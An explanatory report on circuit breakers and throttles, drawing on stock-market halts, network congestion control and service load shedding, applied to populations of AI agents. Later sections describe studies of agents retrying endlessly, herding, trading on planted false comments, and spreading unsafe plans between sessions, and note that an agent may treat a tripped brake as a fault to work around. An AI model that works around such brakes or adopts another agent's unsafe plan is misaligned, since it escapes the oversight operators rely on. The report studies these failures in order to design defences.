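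None of the US thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20% tripped until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the 7% threshold tripped four times in eight trading days. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, which the exchanges formed with advisers from large trading firms, compiled a timeline of the halts, precise to the second.

| Date in 2020 | Start of halt (New York time) | Lowest point of the day | Change at the close |
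|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.18% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The brake worked mechanically. Each time, the exchanges and regulators opened a conference call before the index had fallen 7%. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them. Within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, auctions had set new opening prices and all the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again.

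The main flaw was a mismatch between the futures and stock markets. Futures on the S&P 500 could fall by no more than 5% overnight, and they reached that limit before three of the four halts. Traders could not tell from the futures how much further prices would drop when the stock market opened, and on 16 March the index fell more than 7% in the first second of trading. CME widened its overnight limit to 7% in October 2020. Trading below that level stops until someone is willing to buy at it. NBC Miami reported that one night, futures on the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, briefly reached the limit and then rose.

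The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm, but found the evidence inconclusive on whether they had calmed the market.

### Ten halts in South Korea

The US has apparently had no market-wide halt since March 2020. On 20 November 2026, the S&P 500 fell 3.59% in a sell-off of AI companies that one strategist called "panic selling", but a halt requires a fall about twice as large. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* that markets in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea fell more steeply that day.

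South Korea has had by far the most experience with halts recently. Its rule stops trading for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down 8% for a minute. A second halt follows at 15%, and the market closes for the day at 20% (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The exchange used the rule on 28 July 2026 and again the next day, its eighth halt of the year (The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall*, 2026). On 15 October it halted both the KOSPI and the Kosdaq, an index of smaller companies (Silva, *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*, 2026). The tenth halt came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

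South Korea also has a milder brake, the sidecar, which stops only program trading (computers sending orders for many shares at once). It trips when index futures have been down 5% for a minute, and it lasts five minutes. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes its use on 23 November, for the second session in a row. On 28 July the sidecar tripped early in the morning but did not prevent the larger halt, and by 10:16 the KOSPI was down 8.04%. Regulators elsewhere might still find it attractive as a model for AI agents, because it slows automated traders as a class and leaves people free to trade.

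The index fell by a third, from about 6,200 points during the July halt to about 4,200 during the November sidecar. The halts did not stop the decline, but this is weak evidence against them, because they are meant to give investors time to think and find buyers, and many investors had concluded that AI-related shares were worth less.

Ten halts in a year may also reflect the type of investor in the market. In July, critics said the swings were made worse by funds that multiply the daily return of a single stock, either Samsung Electronics or SK hynix. A $100 million fund that doubles the daily return needs $200 million of exposure to the shares. If they fall by 10%, the fund loses $20 million, which leaves it with $80 million in value and $180 million of exposure. It now needs only $160 million of exposure, so it sells $20 million. Like the portfolio insurers of 1987, these funds sell because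 prices have fallen. Jun (2026), in *Tighter ETF rules likely as gov't moves to strengthen investor protection*, reports that the government was considering lower limits on this multiplication, among other rules. Such limits would reduce the feedback between falling prices and selling, so the market would depend less on trading halts.

### How a halt could cause the fall it is meant to stop

The main objection to halts is that traders who expect a halt sell earlier and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the halt threshold seems to attract the price.

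Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, a finance professor, set out the reasoning in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* in 1994. Suppose an investor has to sell a large block of shares today. The investor would normally sell half in the morning and half in the afternoon, because one large sale pushes the price down more than two smaller ones. But if the price is close to the threshold, trading may stop before the afternoon. The investor would rather accept a poor price than risk not selling, and so sells the whole block in the morning. Other investors do the same, and their combined sales make the price more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

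Subrahmanyam also considered two markets that trade the same asset, where a fall in the main one halts both. As the price in the main market nears the threshold, traders move to the other market to avoid setting off the halt with their own orders. Volatility then falls in the main market and rises in the other.

The magnet effect can also arise from borrowing. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model two investors who disagree about the stock market's prospects. The optimist borrows to hold more shares. This is safe enough while the market is open, because the optimist can sell a little each time the price slips. But the optimist can't sell during a halt, when bad news could cause a loss greater than everything they own, so they have to repay the debt before trading stops.

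As the price approaches the threshold, the optimist therefore has to sell, and the only buyer is the pessimist, who will pay less. Although neither investor panics or makes a mistake, the price falls further than the news alone would justify, and each new piece of bad news moves it more. Without a halt rule, the average price in the same market is higher, according to a summary of the model by MIT Sloan, the business school where lead author Hui Chen teaches.

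Chen and colleagues find that halts can raise or lower overall welfare in the model. Halts hurt investors who trade to share risk, but they can help when much of the trading comes from mistaken beliefs.

Both arguments depend on traders knowing where the threshold is. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds that the magnet effect is weaker when halts are triggered by volatility instead of by a price. Hidden trigger conditions, as in the DeepMind proposal for AI agents, would also make it harder for agents to rush to act before a halt. But agents might learn the rough threshold from experience, and people who depend on the agents would find it harder to prepare for a halt.

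### Evidence on the magnet effect

Studies of actual markets disagree. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the model, in which volatility and trading both rise sharply near the threshold. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) used detailed trading data on a small group of shares that hit their upper daily price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong once the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. The small sample makes the size of the effect uncertain, but the result suggests that two brakes can strengthen each other's side effects.

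In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee concluded from evidence from China that selling grew more intense as the market neared a 7% fall. It recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% to 10%. After March 2020, the Working Group argued against the change. On 11 March, the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then turned back before reaching the 7% threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell more than 7% but less than 13%, the second threshold. The group therefore saw no sign that either threshold had drawn the index towards it. The subcommittee member who also sat on the Working Group agreed.

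This argument is weaker than it looks, because a magnet effect at 7% would show up before the halt, as faster selling on the way down. The index's moves after the halt are weak evidence about this effect, since a second halt at 7% was no longer possible. The turn at 6.07% is a counterexample, but only one. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold, as the magnet effect predicts. Bad news that was still spreading could have produced the same pattern.

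The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* reports the most detailed evidence on the other side. The federation measured returns, volatility, trading costs and the balance of buy and sell orders around the four halts, for shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, traders held back from aggressive trading just before a halt, and selling pressure eased after it. The federation has an interest in this result because it represents exchanges, which run the halts, but the finding is still direct evidence of how traders behaved just before trading stopped.

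There is more research on daily price limits for single shares, because shares reach those limits far more often than whole markets halt. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) examined trading in all the main Chinese shares before they hit their limits, using data from 2000 to 2011. It found that trading calmed as the limit approached, especially when prices were falling, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. An earlier study of the same markets, *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015), notes that the literature had reached no consensus. It cites a magnet effect in South Korea and a tendency for prices to turn back in US Treasury bond futures. These results may not apply to market-wide halts, because price limits are a gentler brake and traders in many markets can keep trading at the limit.

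### Why nobody knows what would have happened without a halt

Halts occur when prices are moving most violently, and such movements usually subside without intervention, so a market that is calmer after a halt might have become just as calm without one. US volatility also tends to be highest in the first minutes of the day and then to decline. Three of the four halts in March 2020 began within six minutes of the opening, so researchers had almost no trading before the halt to compare with what followed. The SEC found the Working Group's evidence inconclusive for both reasons. It added that some share prices had become more volatile after reopening, though it could not show that the halts had caused this either.

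A market-wide halt stops every share at once, so there is no untreated group to compare against, as there would be in a medical trial. The exchanges' comparison of shares inside and outside the S&P 500 has the same problem, because both groups stopped trading. Comparing countries is also difficult. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict halts in 1987 and some of the largest losses, but those countries differed from others in many ways besides their halts.

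There are also very few cases to study, since the S&P 500 fell 7% below its previous close on only 16 days between 1962 and the Working Group's 2021 report. Quiet days are not a clean comparison, because traders know the rule and may behave differently because of it. If the magnet effect is real, it can make prices more volatile even on a day when the index falls 6% and then turns back, though no halt is recorded that day.

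## How computer networks limit traffic

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, dropped from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first in a series of "congestion collapses", in which the early internet was full of traffic but delivered very little of it. Unlike a trading halt, most of the brakes engineers developed in response slow traffic without stopping it. AI agents already encounter these brakes, since every request to an online tool crosses a network.

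Data travels across the internet in small packets. A router passes each packet to the next link, and if packets arrive faster than that link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue. Once the queue is full, the router drops whatever arrives next. The receiving computer acknowledges the packets it gets. If an acknowledgement doesn't come back within a set time, the sender resends the packet.

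In 1986 that set time was often too short. Delays become less predictable as a network fills up. Jacobson calculated that at 75% of capacity, the round-trip time (from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement) should vary by a factor of sixteen. The usual timers could handle loads of only up to about 30%. On a busier network, senders retransmitted packets that were still waiting in a queue. The duplicates lengthened the queue, which delayed more packets and led to more duplicates. By November 1988, routers commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets because their queues had overflowed, according to the revised version of the paper (Jacobson and Karels, 1988).

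### Slow increases and sharp cuts

Jacobson and a colleague, Mike Karels, changed the senders' software and left the routers alone. Besides improving the timers, they gave each sender a congestion window, a limit on how many packets it may have in transit without an acknowledgement. The window changes as follows:

- A new connection starts with a window of one packet and doubles it with every round trip.
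- On a timeout, the sender records half its current window as a target, goes back to one packet and doubles again until it reaches the target.
- Above the target, it adds only one packet per round trip until the next timeout.

Under exponential backoff, a sender that has to resend a packet waits longer before each new attempt, typically twice as long as the time before.

The rules treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion. This is usually correct, because on most paths damage in transit destroys far fewer than 1% of packets. A queue overflows when the combined traffic exceeds what the link can carry, and the router drops packets without identifying the sender responsible. Each sender thus reduces its own traffic when the total is too high, without measuring that total.

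Senders cut their sending rates more sharply than they raise them because a network fills up easily and recovers slowly. During congestion, traffic left over from one moment adds to the traffic of the next, so queues grow exponentially, and senders have to slow down at least as fast. If they also sped up exponentially, they would soon exceed the network's capacity again.

Jacobson could run the same traffic with and without the window rules, whereas stock exchanges can't rerun a crash without the halt. Four machines each sent one megabyte over a shared link. Without the rules, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions, and the transfers wasted about a quarter of the link's capacity. One transfer got 0.5 kilobytes per second while the others got between 5 and 8. With the rules, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the transfers used the whole link. Two got 8 kilobytes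 per second and two got 4.5. Jacobson traced the difference to older software on some of the receiving machines.

In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) explain why users get close to equal shares of a link when they raise their sending rates by a constant and cut them by a fraction. Suppose two users share a link that can carry 100 packets per second. User A sends 10 packets per second and user B sends 70. Both add one at each step until the total exceeds 100, and then both halve their rates.

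| | User A | User B | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 70 | 60 | 0.64 |
| After the first cut | 10.5 | 40.5 | 30 | 0.74 |
| After the second cut | 17.8 | 32.8 | 15 | 0.92 |
| After the third cut | 21.4 | 28.9 | 7.5 | 0.98 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. If the users instead subtracted a fixed amount during congestion, the gap would stay at 60. If they raised and cut their rates by the same percentages, B would always send seven times as much as A. The fairness index is the square of the sum of the rates, divided by the number of users times the sum of the squared rates. It equals 1 when all rates are equal.

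Chiu and Jain assume that all users receive the same feedback at the same time and respond to it. Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call uniform feedback unrealistic. Real connections with different delays only roughly approach equal shares. The assumption that users respond matters more for AI agents. A sender that never cuts its rate takes the capacity that the others give up, and following the standard is voluntary. Jacobson acknowledged that senders' software could keep traffic within capacity but could not guarantee fair shares, because all the traffic is visible only at the routers.

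### Random early detection

A router that drops packets only when its queue is full signals congestion late, and often to many senders at once. Jacobson therefore wanted routers to signal earlier, when small reductions in sending rate would still be enough. But routers had to distinguish real congestion from a short burst, because a router that reacts to every burst leaves its link idle.

Random early detection, which Sally Floyd and Jacobson published in 1993, deals with bursts by using a smoothed average of the queue length. Below a lower limit, the router drops nothing. Between the lower and an upper limit, it drops each arriving packet with a probability that rises with the average queue:

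drop probability = p × (average queue − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Here p is the highest drop probability between the two limits. Above the upper limit, the router drops every packet. With limits of 20 and 60 packets and p = 10%, the drop probability is 2.5% at an average queue of 30 packets and 7.5% at an average of 50.

The router chooses packets at random, so fast senders receive more of the warnings. A sender responsible for 40% of the packets will have about 40% of the drops, even though the router keeps no record of who sent what. Randomness also spreads the drops over time, so the senders don't all slow down and then speed up together.

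This gradual response is unlikely to create a magnet effect like the one trading halts may have. Between the two limits, a slightly longer queue only slightly raises the chance of a drop, so senders gain little by rushing. But the method depends on senders slowing down when they lose a packet. If they sent more copies instead, early drops would make the congestion worse.

### Circuit breakers for traffic that does not slow down

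Some traffic lacks the window rules, and even traffic that has them can overload a link if it consists of many short transfers that finish before they detect a loss. For these cases, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, recommends a last resort in a 2017 document numbered RFC 8084. Fairhurst (2017), in *Network Transport Circuit Breakers*, describes how it works:

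1. One meter counts the packets entering a stretch of the network and another counts those leaving it.
2. The difference gives the loss rate for each measurement period, which must be longer than ordinary congestion control needs to react.
3. The breaker trips only if loss stays excessive, for example above 10% in three successive periods.
4. It then stops all the traffic that contributed to the congestion, or cuts it by at least a factor of ten.

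If 50,000 packets enter in ten seconds and 44,000 leave, the loss is 12%. The breaker would trip after the third such period in a row, or about 30 seconds. Jacobson's senders would have halved their windows many times by then. The breaker's cut is drastic because these gentler controls have already failed to stop the loss.

The cut must last at least as long as the interval used to trigger it, and an operator usually has to restore the traffic. The reset can be automatic, but it should not happen immediately or while there is still evidence of congestion.

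RFC 8084 also covers missing measurements. If the meters' reports travel along the same path as the traffic, repeated loss of reports suggests congestion, so the breaker should trip. If they travel separately, the breaker should not trip, because the reporting link may have failed by itself. A brake for AI agents that relied on counts from several companies would need a similar rule for a company that stopped reporting. It would also need to authenticate the counts. Fairhurst warns that an attacker could inject false reports of heavy loss to make the breaker cut off other people's traffic.

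Applications often can't detect that a breaker has tripped, or where. An agent would probably notice only that a tool had stopped responding, and might treat this as a fault to work around.

### Load shedding in online services

Online services can refuse requests to keep their servers from failing. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes several layers of protection.

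Each customer of a service has a quota. In the chapter's example, the service has 10,000 processors but its four largest quotas add up to 13,000, because the customers are unlikely to all need their full quotas at once. This uses the machines efficiently, but quotas alone can't prevent an overload, just as individual caps could not protect the booking service. Google measures most quotas in processor time because some requests take much more of it to answer than others.

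Google's systems mark each request with one of four levels of importance, and an overloaded server refuses the least important requests first. Batch jobs that can wait for hours rank low. Search suggestions that appear while a user is typing can also rank low, even though they have to arrive quickly, because users can manage without them. Requests triggered by another request inherit its level. A similar rule could stop a low-priority AI agent from gaining priority by launching helpers.

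Refusing a request also costs something. For a simple lookup, it costs almost as much as answering, so a server can become overloaded by refusals alone. Google therefore makes the client, the program that sends the requests, drop some of them before they reach the network. Google's name for this is adaptive throttling. Each client counts the requests that its application attempted in the last two minutes and the number that the server accepted. It then drops new requests with this probability:

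max(0, (requests − K × accepts) / (requests + 1))

With K = 2, the client drops nothing as long as the server accepts at least half of its requests. If the application attempted 1,000 requests and the server accepted 300, the client drops each new request with probability (1,000 − 600) / 1,001, or about 40%. If the application keeps attempting requests at the same rate, about 600 of every 1,000 reach the server, which accepts 300 and refuses 300. With K = 1.1, the client would drop 67%, and the server would refuse only about 30.

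Google generally prefers K = 2, even though the server then has to refuse more requests, because clients that keep sending requests find out sooner when the server has recovered. The count of attempted requests includes those that the client dropped itself, so an application that attempts more requests has a larger share of them dropped.

Adaptive throttling needs no central controller and no knowledge of other clients, and Google reports that it works well in practice. It works less well for clients that contact a service only occasionally, because they have too little recent history. Many AI agents are likely to have this problem, since one agent may call a dozen tools two or three times each. Google can also build the throttle into its clients because it writes the software on both sides, whereas an outside service can't install one inside someone else's agent.

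### How retries keep a system overloaded

When a server refuses a request, the client may send it again. If a datacentre refuses most of its traffic and every client makes up to three attempts per request, the number of requests rises to almost three times the original. Google also limits retries to about 10% of each client's requests, which keeps the total to about 1.1 times the original.

The increase is larger when several layers of software retry. A web page may call a service that calls a second service, which in turn calls a database. Suppose that each layer makes up to three retries and that each attempt fails with probability q. The average number of attempts per layer is then

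1 + q + q² + q³

If each attempt at a request fails with probability q and a layer retries up to three times, it makes an average of 1 + q + q² + q³ attempts per request. With q = 0.3, this average is 1.417. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) calculates that over three layers, traffic at the last one can reach 1.417³, or 2.85 times normal. With q = 0.5, it can reach 6.59 times normal. Google's remedy is to let only the layer directly above a failure retry. If those retries fail, that layer passes an error upwards with an instruction not to try again.

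Retries can also keep a system overloaded after the original problem has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern and gave it a common framework. Brooker (2021) recommends the paper but says it overstates its novelty, because control engineers and health-care researchers already knew of similar problems.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client that has waited four steps without an answer sends its request again. If a short surge leaves 70 requests in the queue, a new request waits two steps, so no client retries. The server's spare capacity of five requests per step then clears the queue in 14 steps.

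Now suppose a longer surge leaves 200 requests in the queue. A new request waits almost six steps, so its client sends a second copy after four. Soon about 60 requests arrive per step, half of them copies, and the queue grows even though the surge is over. The server also spends much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered. Any brake that released as soon as the surge ended would release too early.

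Farahbakhsh and colleagues call cutting client traffic the standard response but argue that it leaves the cause in place. In their model, exponential backoff prevents the collapse but adds delays. A server that answers first attempts before retries also prevents the collapse, without those delays. They define the underlying fault as a cycle in which components that are each stabilising on their own destabilise each other. Retrying is sensible for any one client, as selling was for any one fund in 1987.

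Metastable failures are a recurring cause of severe outages. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 cases at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were of this type. Retries sustained more than half of the cases, and engineers reduced the load directly in more than 55% of the recoveries. The failures most commonly lasted four to ten hours. Their true frequency is uncertain because companies seldom publish reports on minor incidents, and Huang and colleagues had to use judgement where the public reports lacked detail.

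Operators often accept the risk because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests per second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the service accept 3,000 per second. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Tools for estimating such risks are at an early stage. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulations and emulated services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable.

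### When the client is an AI agent

An ordinary client follows a retry rule that an engineer chose. An AI agent adds a layer where a language model decides whether to try again, give up or use another tool. Suppose a software library makes three attempts per call, the agent makes a failing call three times, and a supervising agent gives the failed task to three helpers in turn. One task can then produce 27 requests. Google's rule of retrying at only one layer would prevent this, but every layer has to follow it, and the layers may belong to different companies.

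Whether agents retry at once depends heavily on the information in the refusal. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models on 24 scenarios in which a tool reported that the agent had exceeded its rate limit. When the message read only "Wait before retrying", the agents gave up without completing the call in 94% of trials. When it included an instruction to wait a few seconds and the name of the tool to call again, the recovery rate rose from 6% to 88%, and the average number of tool calls per trial rose from 0.37 to 1.42.

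An agent that gives up protects the service but fails its user. The result also suggests that a service could change the behaviour of many agents at once by editing one line of text. If that line set the same waiting time for every agent, they might all return at once, which is why engineers usually randomise waiting times.

Agents can also be too persistent. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), the software around the models retried up to eight times after rate-limit errors, at increasing, partly random intervals. But the models sometimes kept calling the same failing tool until the conversation exceeded its length limit. Careful retry rules in the surrounding software do not help when the model decides how to handle a failure.

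After a timeout, an agent can't tell whether the tool carried out the request, so retrying may repeat the action, such as booking a second flight, as well as adding load. In a simulation with two workflows, *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the outcome before retrying greatly reduced the duplicates.

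A service can also prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that identifies a retry as a copy of an earlier request. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, gave models a valid key together with a second, irrelevant one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the irrelevant one was described as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the valid key every time. A service therefore can't assume that every agent calling it will reuse the valid key reliably.

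Measurements with many agents are rarer. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) report accidentally hitting the rate limits of Anthropic's command-line agent when they ran it with more than four parallel workers, in a study of how agents respond to criticism on online forums. The apparent error rate reached 82% for two of the forum communities, but fell below 2% with one or two workers. The agent's built-in queue had not prevented the cascade of errors. The team's software at first recorded the errors as decisions by the agent not to reply, so the overload looked like a change in the agent's behaviour. This was one team's experience and not a controlled test, but the same confusion could mislead anyone who monitors agents by their output.

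Switching to another service can spread the overload. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, another chapter of Google's handbook, gives the example of two clusters of servers. When one fails, its traffic moves to the other. The second cluster's load then rises from 1,000 to 1,200 requests per second, which is more than it can handle.

*ContinuityBench* (2026) reports a more extreme case with language models. When the main model provider failed, 100 simultaneous requests moved to a backup that allowed 15 per minute. The backup refused most of them, and the refused requests all retried together every two seconds, so the limit never reset. Spreading the retries randomly over time let the backup recover. Fixed routing software made the switch in this test, but agents that choose the same alternative tool would produce a similar surge. A brake on a single service could also cause such a surge by sending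 its agents to a competitor.

Putting the brake in the software between the agents and the service makes it depend less on each model's decisions. *HiveMind* (2026) does this for agents that share access to a model provider, by limiting how many requests they may have running at once. The limit rises by 0.5 at a time while responses are fast enough, and halves when responses slow down or the provider returns an error. This applies Jacobson's rule to agents, but only those whose owner sends their traffic through HiveMind.

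Clients with different owners can share a limit without seeing each other's traffic. Farkiani, Liu and Crowley (2025) tested this in *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*, using ordinary programs instead of AI agents. They note that services usually count refused requests towards the quota, so failed retries use up capacity that could have gone to successful requests. Five clients with exponential backoff were refused many times because each had to guess when capacity was free.

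Farkiani and colleagues then let each client raise its rate after a success and halve it after a refusal. At the heaviest load, refusals fell by 70%. When the clients also reported their traffic to a shared server, which sent back the total, refusals fell by 97%, though the job took about 20% longer than with backoff. The clients had to cooperate with the shared server, but the service that set the limit did not.

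## How populations of AI agents fail together

The brakes on computer networks deal with excess traffic, but AI agents can also fail together without sending much traffic, for instance by acting on the same false report or copying each other's rule-breaking. Researchers have tested several of these failures separately. Most of the "agents" in their experiments are language models that answer one or two questions per turn and use no tools, which makes them simpler than working AI agents.

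### Overloading a shared resource

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tests language models on the El Farol bar problem. In each round of this game, every agent decides whether to request one unit of a resource with a fixed capacity, such as electricity or computing power. If the requests stay within capacity, the agents that asked gain a point and the others lose one. If the requests exceed capacity, the agents that held back gain the point. The agents know the capacity, the number of players and the totals of the last five to ten rounds, but they can't communicate.

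If four agents share a resource with a capacity of two, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to use it, they will overload it in 31.25% of rounds on average. Language models overloaded it more often, in 53.8% of rounds for smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) and 72.5% for larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reason in similar ways about the same history. After two quiet rounds, each agent concludes that the next round will probably be quiet too, so they all make a request at once. Independent coin tosses don't line up like this. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of the total is

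N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Suppose 1,000 agents each make a request half the time, which gives 500 requests on average. If they choose independently, the standard deviation is about 16 requests. If the correlation between each pair of agents' choices is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 52. This wider variation affects where a brake's threshold can be set.

Mori and Johnson derived this mechanism but did not show that it caused the overloads. In runs where three agents had the same personality, their choices were almost uncorrelated. Agents instructed to be optimistic still exceeded a capacity of one in 89% of rounds, because each asked nearly every time. Three agents that each independently ask 80% of the time would exceed it in 90% of rounds. A brake suits a population that occasionally surges together, but a population that always asks for too much needs a permanently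 lower limit.

About a quarter of the agents made the opposite error and rarely asked. Three of them received no units in 100 rounds. A brake that monitors total demand would not detect this failure.

The exact overload rates deserve little weight. The 43 runs had only three or four agents each, used models that are now old, and varied the agents' personalities along with the size of the model. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, apparently from the same runs, in which 19 of 20 agents belonged to a group whose members took part in an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. At a 72.5% overload rate, the average across all agents would have to be at least 54%, because an overload requires at least three of the four agents to ask.

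### Following earlier agents

Agents can also influence each other when their choices are visible, for example through download counts or ratings. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Only some of them could see how often others had downloaded each song.

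The new version used 13 models and 168,480 agents, each with an invented persona. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without information about the others, and sixteen groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations. In eight of those groups, the most recommended songs were listed first.

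To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of recommendations in a group (p) with its share among the independent agents (q), using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum over all songs of p × log(p / q)

The divergence is zero if the shares match. If independent agents would split their recommendations equally between two songs, but a group that sees the counts splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37.

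The average divergence was about nine times the human figure when agents saw counts in a randomly ordered list, and four times when the list was ranked. Groups with the same model and the same songs often settled on different favourites. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in ranked lists predicted later recommendations better than the songs' independent appeal did.

People in the original experiment partly corrected such accidents. In 15 of 16 human groups, choices in the second half moved closer to the independent ranking. The language models showed no consistent correction, and the average change was close to zero with ranked lists.

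More capable models herded less. With ranked lists, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Newer models may therefore do better, at least on simple tasks. The comparison with people is loose, because people listened to songs by real bands while the models only read lyrics. Each group consisted of copies of one model, and agents earned nothing for being right.

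Herding is harmless when thousands of agents recommend the same song, but it becomes dangerous when they all choose, say, a supplier with limited stock or a faulty piece of software. Even then, pausing the agents would be a poor remedy by itself, because the counts that misled them would still be there when they resumed. Hiding or resetting the counts would address the cause and let the agents keep working.

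### Making the same mistake independently

Agents that never see each other's choices can still act alike if they draw the same conclusions from the same information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and split each model's trades into two parts. The first part is explained by the gap between an asset's value and its price, as when an asset worth $120 sells for $100. The second reflects other influences, such as recent price trends or analysts' opinions. The researchers then measured how strongly the second part was correlated for each of the 21 pairs of models.

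The correlation was higher for pairs of more capable models. Whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to make a population safer by mixing model providers. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N agents is

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

The first term shrinks as the population size N grows, but the second doesn't depend on N. In these data, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many models were averaged, so averaging could remove only about half of the variance.

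Not all of the remainders are mistakes, since a trader may have good reasons to react to news. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations and the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. For actual errors, Ross and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of more than 350 language models, which found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers.

They also simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside programs that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. Acting alike helped here because the agents were right about the asset's value.

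Ross and colleagues then added eight comments per round, all saying the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When the true value was 120 and the price 100, these comments implied the asset was worth less than 100, so agents that believed them sold when they should have bought. With only language models trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With neutral comments, all three models had always done so.

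The false comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so obedience to a shared source may explain as much of the result as shared reasoning does. Each simulated market also used a single model, so the result does not show how a mixture of models from different companies would behave.

Better models herded less in the song experiment but acted more alike in the trading scenarios. Both results can be true, because an agent with better judgement has less need to copy others but may also reach conclusions closer to those of other good models. Progress in AI could therefore reduce herding while making simultaneous errors more common.

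A trading pause would give people time to correct a false report. But a brake that tripped whenever agents agreed would also trip when they were all correcting a wrong price.

### Spreading unsafe behaviour

An agent that would not break a rule on its own may still join in once another agent has. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) models this as an epidemic. An agent's working session starts susceptible. It becomes exposed when it receives an unsafe plan, and infected when it acts on the plan or passes it on. It recovers when it corrects itself or somebody isolates or resets it. The underlying language model doesn't change, because the infection exists only in the text the agent is working from.

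In a large population, a rare first case is likely to occur eventually. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting one, then 100,000 independent decisions produce at least one with a probability of 63%. Whether it spreads depends on the reproduction number:

R₀ = d × q

Here d is the average number of other sessions that receive the unsafe plan from one infected session before it recovers, and q is the probability that a recipient adopts it. If d is 3 and q is 0.4, R₀ is 1.2 and the outbreak can grow very large. If d falls to 2, R₀ is 0.8, and an outbreak infects an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 sessions, including the original one.

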